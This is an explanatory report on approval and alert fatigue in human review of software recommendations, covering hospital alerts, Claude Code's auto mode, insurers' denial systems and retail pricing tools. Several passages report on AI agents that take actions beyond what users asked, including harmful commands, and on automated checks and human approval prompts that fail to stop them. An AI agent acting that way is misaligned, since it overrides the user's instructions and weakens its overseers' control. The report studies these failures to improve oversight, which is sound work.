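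There were good reasons for the blood thinner warning. The danger was specific and well established, and one way past the block was through a pharmacist who knew the drugs. The researchers also looked for patients whose treatment it delayed, which is how they discovered the problem. RealPage allegedly required property managers to justify every disagreement with its software. That kind of requirement is much harder to defend, because it applies equally to dangerous and harmless overrides and treats the software as right in both cases.

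If the deployer wants extra scrutiny of overrides, urgent cases need a quick way through. The call also matters less if it comes after the new rent has taken effect, because the manager still has to explain her decision but doesn't have to persuade anyone before she can act.

A deployer can also ask for reasons for some acceptances. The table shows how long the manager would need for her forty rents if each reason takes four minutes, excluding time spent on calls and typing new rents.

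| When she must give a reason | She accepts all forty | She overrides ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every override | 1 minute | 41 minutes |
| Every override and one acceptance in ten | 17 minutes | 53 minutes |
| One decision in four, chosen at random | 41 minutes | 41 minutes |

Under the last rule, accepting saves her no writing. Under the middle rule, accepting still takes less writing than overriding, but she has to give a reason for every override. Shorter reasons would narrow the difference. If each took one minute, she would spend 5 minutes under the middle rule if she accepted everything and 14 if she overrode ten recommendations.

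The software should choose which acceptances to ask the manager about only after she has made her decisions. Otherwise, she could check those few and accept the rest without checking. It should also ask for a fact, such as which recent lease supports the rent, because she could write "looks fine" without checking anything. She can answer at once if she has already compared the rent with recent leases, and otherwise she will have to look them up.

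Requiring people to explain why they accepted a recommendation, as well as why they refused one, may not help them catch more errors. There is less evidence for this than for the claim that friction changes behaviour. The antibiotic trials can't show whether it helps, because they asked clinicians for reasons only when they prescribed. In Riyadh, doctors faced with enough requests typed anything that would close the box.

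## Count the requests: alert fatigue and approval fatigue

An auditor who has timed a refusal should also find out how many requests the reviewer has to answer. Suppose the property manager has half an hour to review forty recommended rents. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check only ten, however good the screen is. The software's log will usually show how many requests each reviewer gets each hour, and the busiest hours matter more than the average.

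The auditor also needs to know what share of requests called for a decision, meaning that an informed person with enough time might have refused or changed them. The acceptance rate doesn't show this, but the auditor can estimate it by drawing 200 past requests at random and giving them to an experienced manager with the full file and no deadline. If she would have questioned six, the share is about 3%, though with so small a sample it could be from 1% to 6%. At 3%, a manager who gets 80 requests an hour faces two or three that call for a decision and more than 75 that need only a click.

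As a last step, the auditor can compare a reviewer's first ten requests in a session with those after the fiftieth, looking at the share refused and the seconds spent on each. If the software lists the largest rent changes first, refusals will become less common further down the list even when the manager isn't tired. Shuffling the list for a few weeks removes that problem.

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention to warnings after they have seen many, most of little use. Approval fatigue is the same decline in attention to requests for permission. Most research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where software interrupts doctors as they prescribe.

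### How often doctors dismiss warnings

A typical alert warns the doctor that a drug may interact with another, that the dose is high or that the patient has an allergy. She can change the order or override the alert. A 2006 review of 17 papers, included as a chapter in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The main exception was one hospital's most serious overdose warnings, which doctors overrode 27% of the time. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

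*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. The study did not examine what happened to the patients.

Even with an override rate of 92%, many of the overrides were probably right. Poly and colleagues found that the share researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts it was never below 63%, while for alerts about patients with weak kidneys it went as low as 27%. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Two studies looked for harm that heeding the alert would have prevented. One found it in 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

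Better alerts seem to get more attention. The primary-care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had spent years removing unimportant warnings from their system, and clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts that remained. The researchers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rate may be higher among other clinicians, because the sample came from the 62 who overrode most often. But the 68.2% also includes overrides where the clinician promised to monitor the patient, and only 35.5% of those clinicians did. Of the 496 overrides, 214 (43%) were both appropriate and followed by whatever action the clinician's reason for overriding implied.

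*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where the software issued 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, usually after someone had recorded the allergy.

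Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts. They also acknowledge that prescribers may instead be overriding nearly every alert automatically. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that they anticipate such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them. If so, some patients had received the drug before only because someone clicked past an earlier alert, and a record that they received it doesn't show that it was harmless.

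The override rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it wasn't. An auditor can look for the same pattern elsewhere. If the manager accepts 98% of small rent changes and 98% of very large ones, her decisions hardly depend on what is in the request.

### Too many alerts, or the same one too often?

A tired reviewer might need a lighter workload, fewer requests or fewer repeated requests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings.

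Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments accepted reminders about as often as those with fewer. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment. On that pattern, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per appointment would accept about 10% if she got five (0.20 × 0.7 × 0.7). The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats.

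Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, in which people respond to a new alert at first and then gradually stop. They could follow only six new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for just one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated. But they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. It is therefore still unclear whether time alone makes people respond less to alerts.

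The study was observational and couldn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. The number of appointments per year is also a poor measure of how rushed each one was, so the workload finding doesn't mean that a manager can check 80 rents an hour. It does suggest that hiring more reviewers may help an employer little if each reviewer still gets just as many repeated requests. The auditor should count repeats separately, because they are often the easiest requests to remove.

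The timing of alerts also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for another task and getting an alert about the patient's resuscitation status. Staff surveys may miss fatigue among people who don't rely on the alerts, as another remark in the study suggests: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there."

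### Why vendors warn too much

A vendor potentially has much more to lose from a missing warning than from an unnecessary one. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, report that vendors' lawyers warned that a missing drug interaction could become the focus of a lawsuit. Some vendors' contracts also stopped hospitals from changing how severely the software rated an interaction. Fear of liability had shaped the products even though there was practically no case law on the subject.

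Suppose a warning prevents one serious injury for every 10,000 times it appears, and each appearance takes a doctor five seconds. Doctors then spend about 14 hours per injury prevented, which may well be worth it. But the vendor pays for none of those hours. It also doesn't bear the consequences if a doctor who has dismissed fifty such warnings misses the one about a dangerous dose.

The warnings can move legal risk to the doctor, because the software records every alert she dismisses and a patient's lawyer can use that record to show that she ignored a warning. Ridgely and Greenberg argue that a shorter list of important interactions, endorsed by the profession, would probably become part of the standard by which courts judge doctors. Leaving out a trivial warning would then create little legal risk for anyone. This is plausible, but there have been too few cases to test it.

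Liability is only one cause of excessive alerts. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, blame software that treats too many drugs as related, and allergy lists in which staff have recorded ordinary side effects as allergies. A hospital can correct its own lists without the vendor's permission.

Cutting alerts is also difficult. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether their hospital could switch off 24 frequently overridden alerts, and found few that it could switch off safely. Adding a level of seriousness to the alert text left doctors better informed, but they overrode more alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts.

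Vendors of AI agents have a similar reason to make their agents ask for permission too often. If an agent asks before every step, the vendor can cite the user's approval when something goes wrong. Vendors also have a reason to make agents ask too rarely, because interruptions annoy customers.

### The easiest answer

Dismissing an alert and rejecting a recommendation usually take very different amounts of effort, so it would be a mistake for a buyer to conclude from the hospital studies that professionals are suspicious of computers and will be quick to reject an AI system's recommendations.

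| What the software shows | Easiest response | What the reviewer does to the software's advice | What gets through when she responds by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about a prescription | Dismiss it and continue | Rejects it | A harmful prescription |
| A recommended rent | Accept it | Follows it | A wrong rent |
| An agent's request to run a command | Approve it | Follows it | A harmful command |

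Doctors mostly dismiss warnings, whereas automation bias would lead them to obey too many. The alert studies are therefore evidence that people faced with many requests get into the habit of choosing the easiest response, not that they defer to machines. In the Philadelphia trial of a warning that was deliberately hard to override, clinicians abandoned the order after more than half of the warnings, as one would expect if effort matters.

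Reviewers may instead be sticking to their own plans, which would explain much of the same evidence. A doctor who dismisses a warning is going ahead with a prescription she has already chosen, and a programmer who approves a command is going ahead with a task she gave the agent. This explanation fits the property manager less well, because she often has no rent in mind before she sees the recommendation. Under either explanation, the practical point for a buyer is that the response most likely to become a habit is the one that gets the reviewer back to work.

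### Claude Code: 97% of commands and 61% of plans

The largest published figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. By default, it used to request approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks.

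An approval rate of 97% may mean only that nearly all the commands were harmless. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a rate of 93%, and the increase could mean that users had become less attentive or that the agent had improved.

The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that developers will object when they have something to object to. But plans and commands differ in more than their number. A developer may reject a plan just to have one step changed, and doing so before work starts wastes little effort. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in products show only a single-line raw command. The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore come from fatigue, poor information or the nature of planning,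 and these figures aren't enough to separate those causes.

Poor information is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

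Many Claude Code users had also stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. About 62% of users had at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In the small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully.

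Approval fatigue matters when a vendor uses past approvals to decide which actions no longer need approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. For example, a developer may have approved the same kind of command forty times without reading any of them.

### One dangerous command

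Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so in this experiment adding human review to the automated check would have stopped very few more commands.

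The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect fatigue, but it could also partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who read every request carefully may see fewer of them in a session. Even early on, about five in six testers approved a dangerous command, so fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main reason they missed it. Some may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their own work, while others may not have understood the command or may not have cared.

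The testers had little reason to care. The code wasn't theirs, and approving a destructive command in a test environment would not harm them. In the earlier inequality, L (the loss the reviewer bears when an error gets through) was close to zero, so checking wasn't worth the effort. A developer who could lose her company's database has far more reason to check. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but a poor estimate of how many developers would do so at work.

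The experiment also tested people only with Anthropic's own approval request. Two smaller studies found that people stopped harmful actions far more often when such actions were common.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when the same facts were arranged to spell out the consequence of the action. The difference between the last two could be chance. People also became slightly more likely to refuse safe requests.

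Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Those who approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 54% for the automated reviewer and about 40% for people with standing rules. The gap between the first two is too small to show that either was better.

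| Study and type of request | Requests per person | Harmful or excessive ones | Share of those that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission to run a command | Often dozens | One | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 12 | 6 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 18 | 7 | About 60% |

The participants, tasks and screens all differed, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity, but the gap is consistent with people checking less when errors are rare. If they do, a vendor can get almost any result it likes by choosing how many bad requests to include in a test. A deployer that plants errors to test its own reviewers should keep those errors about as rare as real ones.

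Better information takes time to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds when the prompt spelled out the consequence. At the slower pace, a developer who got 200 requests a day would need about 1 hour and 50 minutes to answer them. A better screen can help someone who makes ten decisions a day, but it can't fix a process that requires hundreds.

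Cutting the number of requests isn't enough either. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the participants who wrote them stopped fewer excessive actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made the remaining requests look safer, but the three designs differed in too many ways to tell.

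### Anthropic's reasons for asking less

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, according to its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, citing the tester study and its other results. Users who had chosen a different default kept it. In October it announced that it would extend the change to most Claude apps on those plans.

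Anthropic benefits when customers adopt auto mode. It reports that users at business customers that adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and that the agent can work for longer without interruption. With fewer pauses, customers who pay by use also run up charges faster. A companion piece, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), describes human oversight as "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic designed the approval requests that users clicked through, ran the study that showed them doing so, and sells the replacement. It did absorb one cost, since it no longer charges users on the affected plans for the extra computing that the automated check needs.

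Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged in each group. If both groups were the same size and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have more harmful sessions (72, compared with 63) despite its lower percentage.

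The 89% figure also needs to be read alongside the share of harmless commands blocked, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. The earlier engineering post reports a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The post describes switching to the automated check as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

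Even so, the case for Anthropic's conclusion is fairly strong. For many users, the realistic alternative was an agent running with no checks or a person clicking "approve" without reading, and an automated check can improve on either without matching a careful reviewer. Willison (2026), an independent developer who has long worried about the security of such agents, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to approve every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

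The results don't support removing people from decisions where they have time, information and something at stake. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that adopts auto mode could have a developer approve the plan and any such change, let the software decide on routine commands, and log those decisions as the software's.

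## Look at how reviewers are measured and rewarded

A reviewer with a fair screen and a manageable number of requests may still approve everything if refusals make her look bad at work. The auditor should ask for whatever her employer uses to judge her, including the dashboard her boss sees, her targets, the appraisal form and the bonus rules. The auditor should also ask where each measure came from, because the vendor may have proposed some of them. RealPage's clients, for example, allegedly agreed to judge its software by revenue growth.

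One test is to pick five recent overrides that everyone now agrees were right and trace how each affected the reviewer's figures. Suppose the property manager refused a recommended rent of $2,900 and let the flat at a sensible price the same week. If the refusal affected her figures only by lowering her acceptance rate and slowing her pace, her employer has given her a reason not to refuse again. In the earlier inequality, a penalty for refusing raises r, the cost of an override. A reward for stopping errors works like a higher L, because she loses the reward when she lets an error through.

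### Agreement, speed and results

| What the employer measures | Example | What a correct refusal does to her score | Score if she accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | Share of recommended rents she accepts | Lowers it | Perfect |
| Speed or volume | Rents she processes per hour | Lowers it, because refusing takes longer | Excellent |
| Results | Her building's revenue compared with similar buildings | Raises it, usually by very little | Slightly worse, once the wrong rents do damage |

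An employer can work out the highest agreement rate that a good reviewer could reach. If 3 in 100 recommended rents are wrong, and another 4 should be changed because of information that the manager has but the software lacks, a manager who reviewed perfectly would accept 93. To meet a target of 95%, she would have to accept two rents that she knows she should change. At 99%, she would have to accept six.

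Results are the fairest thing to measure, but it is hard to judge one person's checking from them. A careful manager who stops 24 wrong rents in 1,000 recommendations saves $12,000 if each error costs $500. If those recommendations cover a year at her building, which brings in about $6.8 million, her care adds less than 0.2% to revenue, and any change in the local market would hide it. Software can measure agreement and speed every day, which may be why employers rely on those measures.

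Holding people accountable for their accuracy seems to help. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. The automated aids were much simpler than today's, though, and newer experiments with money gave mixed results. A bonus reduced overreliance in the maze study, but a prize made no difference in the emissions study. Expecting to explain a decision may work better than hoping for a prize, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle it.

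### naviHealth: staying within 1% of the prediction

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient will need, as Potter, a critic of health insurers, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Because it makes predictions from data on past patients, it is AI in the usual sense of the word.

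The health news site STAT investigated how naviHealth's staff used these predictions. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), which summarised the findings, naviHealth gave its case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later narrowed it to 1%. STAT wrote in its summary for the Online Journalism Awards that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk losing their jobs.

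The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days for one patient, a woman named Walter. Three per cent of that is 12 hours, and 1% is four hours. The target applied to stays overall, so a case manager could in principle let one patient stay longer if others left sooner. A case manager with 100 patients like Walter would have 1,660 predicted days and, at 1%, a margin of 16.6 days. If three of those patients caught infections and each needed six more days, the extra 18 days would make her miss the target unless she sent somebody else home early.

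A target like this also makes the evidence that might have justified it unreliable, because once staff end most stays close to the predicted day, the predictions look accurate regardless of what the patients needed.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide, and a naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that nH Predict isn't used to make coverage decisions. That may be technically true, since a doctor made the formal decision. But STAT reported that the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when other employees argued that a patient needed more time. STAT's reporters Ross and Herman found in Walter's records that a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. A target could have an innocent purpose, such as spotting case managers who extend stays to avoid arguments with families, but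 a company with only that aim could investigate unusual stays without threatening anyone's job.

Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. naviHealth supplied the prediction, provided a doctor who assessed her coverage, and set the target for its own staff. An insurer in that position should ask its vendor what targets the vendor's staff must meet before it treats their agreement with the software as a second opinion.

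In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. UnitedHealthcare had paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then denied further coverage, so his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

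The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If 0.2% of denials are appealed, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be used to estimate how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Potter also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least about 9.6% of all denials. When only 0.2% of denials are appealed, reversals are a poor measure of a reviewer, because a case manager with 500 denials would expect to see just one appeal.

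By late September 2026, the Lokken case had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information, according to Potter. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faced a class action on nearly identical facts. Both companies were still defending themselves.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

Cigna's PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) is a much simpler system of fixed rules. Staff listed the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for each illness, and a computer flags any claim that doesn't match. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it learns from data. Cigna built it for its own use more than a decade ago, so no outside vendor was involved.

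Many US states require a doctor at the insurance company to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 PxDx denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

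Each month, Cigna's doctors received a spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared these cases. ProPublica doesn't report that their pay depended on their speed, and pressure to work fast may not have been the main problem. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would have taken her 5,000 hours, so no appraisal system could have enabled her to review that many claims properly.

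Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said that the system reviews claims only after treatment and so never denies anyone care. But an internal presentation from 2014 fits poorly with the claim about faster payment. At the time, Cigna was paying every claim for a particular nerve test without review. Staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let Cigna turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it.

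Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, defended it on cost. Each nerve-test denial would have saved about $135, while former executives said that a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. That is a decent reason to let the software decide small claims openly, but not to put a doctor's signature on the letter. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received such a letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. He needed seven months and an outside reviewer to get Cigna to pay. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

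Patients sued Cigna, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue the claims based on PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed that the system had never handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and these patients had none. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence. Patients will usually have trouble proving how an insurer reached a decision unless the law makes the insurer record and disclose how it did so.

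The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to amend those claims. He let the remaining plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. Cigna argued that it had discretion to use an algorithm, but according to Mondaq, the court disagreed because the plan terms required a "medical director" to decide whether care was medically necessary. As Courthouse News notes, a ruling at this stage doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. In its formal answer in May 2025, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case was still going on in September 2026.

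### What Zara's managers saw on the screen

The effect of performance measures on reviewers is easier to see at retailers than at insurers. Insurers have an obvious reason to want denials, whereas a retailer and its managers both want more revenue.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies software that recommends clearance prices to managers at the fashion chain Zara. The software forecasts demand and calculates the prices that should bring in the most revenue. It raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, set no target for how often they followed the recommendations, and expected them to do so voluntarily.

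Zara's managers often didn't adopt the prices the software recommended. In the winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores adopted the recommended price 61.0% of the time, and managers at franchises 46.4%. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut that managers made was about 20%. Before the software arrived, they had cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sales. They were still trying to clear their stock, although their pay rewarded revenue. Their screens still showed how long the stock would last, and they departed from the recommendations more often, and by more, when that figure was high.

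Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score, which compared a manager's clearance revenue with the value of the stock at full price. This made no clear difference. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier. Adoption at franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. The earlier score gives managers a point of comparison, so a manager who has 43 now and had 47 a year ago knows she is behind.

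Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the study isn't a randomised trial. Its comparison group, the managers of Zara's own stores, had helped improve the screen. Among franchise managers, the quarter who had followed the software least raised their adoption by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Some of that pattern would appear even if the screen hadn't changed, because people with unusually low or high figures one year tend to be closer to average the next.

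For auditors, this shows that a figure on a dashboard can matter more than the bonus scheme. Zara used such a figure to get managers to agree more often, but an employer could also use one to make reviewers more attentive, for example by showing them how many of their past refusals turned out to be right. Revenue scores also rose over those three years, but the study doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones, so it can't show whether managers also accepted some recommendations they should have refused.

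In another retail experiment, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested what happened when a car-parts retailer let its merchants override a decision-making tool. The overrides significantly reduced profit overall. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing, plausibly because the tool has little sales history to use for a new product. A single target for agreement with the tool would have improved decisions on old parts and worsened those on new ones, so the retailer would do better to track results separately for each type.

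### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity as the number of code changes merged (added to the company's code) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used commercial AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code, but their employer, not the tools' vendors, set the target.

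This volume target is for the people who write code, but it can also affect reviewers, because rejecting a colleague's change or asking for a long revision holds down the number the company wants to double.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
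| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times. For every 100 changes the company once had, 11 of which went through without human review, it now had 310, about 99 of which did. The number of changes with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so each reviewer was commenting on about as many changes as before. Reviewers handled the extra work mainly by approving more changes without commenting, and the company sent the rest to automated review.

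Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. If the AI tools had produced a lot of badly broken code, someone would probably have had to remove it.

It is much weaker evidence that the remaining human review was catching errors. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides undoing the change is the best fix. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for years, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer of these problems. He and colleagues also point out that the share of reverts can fall just because the total number of changes grows.

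The steady revert rate also has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The AI tools may have made fewer mistakes than the developers did. Or the old human review may never have stopped many serious faults, in which case the company lost little by cutting it. To know which is true, someone would have to look at what reviewers found rather than what happened to the changes they approved.

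A developer can read a good change closely and have nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping. About half of all changes got one even before the AI tools took over. The share of changes that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%, which suggests that some were still failing review, although authors may have abandoned some of them and others may still have been waiting.

The target may not be why the reviews became less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, few of which are likely to have had an order like this one. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36% of the original overall rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Throughout, people reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, and the rate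 for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Longer changes would reduce comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful, but the similar decline for both kinds of code suggests that reviewers had too much to read overall.

He and colleagues recommend that companies with targets for output also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The second suggestion is safer because reviewers can meet a target without reviewing carefully. For example, if a company counts comments, a busy reviewer can reach her target by correcting spelling.

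## Test whether reviewers catch errors and redesign the review

To learn whether reviewers stop wrong recommendations, someone has to know which recommendations are wrong and count how many pass review. Counts of comments or seconds per case measure only how busy reviewers are.

Suppose two property managers each review 1,000 recommended rents, of which 50 are wrong. One checks carefully, stops 30 of the wrong rents and mistakenly refuses 19 good ones. The other never reads the list but refuses 49 rents at random to avoid appearing to approve everything. On average, she stops two or three of the wrong ones. Both managers accept 951 rents, or 95.1%.

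| | Careful manager | Careless manager |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Wrong rents stopped, out of 50 | 30 | 2 or 3 |
| Good rents refused, out of 950 | 19 | 46 or 47 |
| Detection rate | 60% | About 5% |
| False refusal rate | 2% | About 5% |

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer stops, and the false refusal rate is the share of correct ones that she refuses. An auditor needs both, because a reviewer who refused everything would stop every error. The two rates are equal when a reviewer's decisions don't depend on whether the recommendation is right, as with the careless manager.

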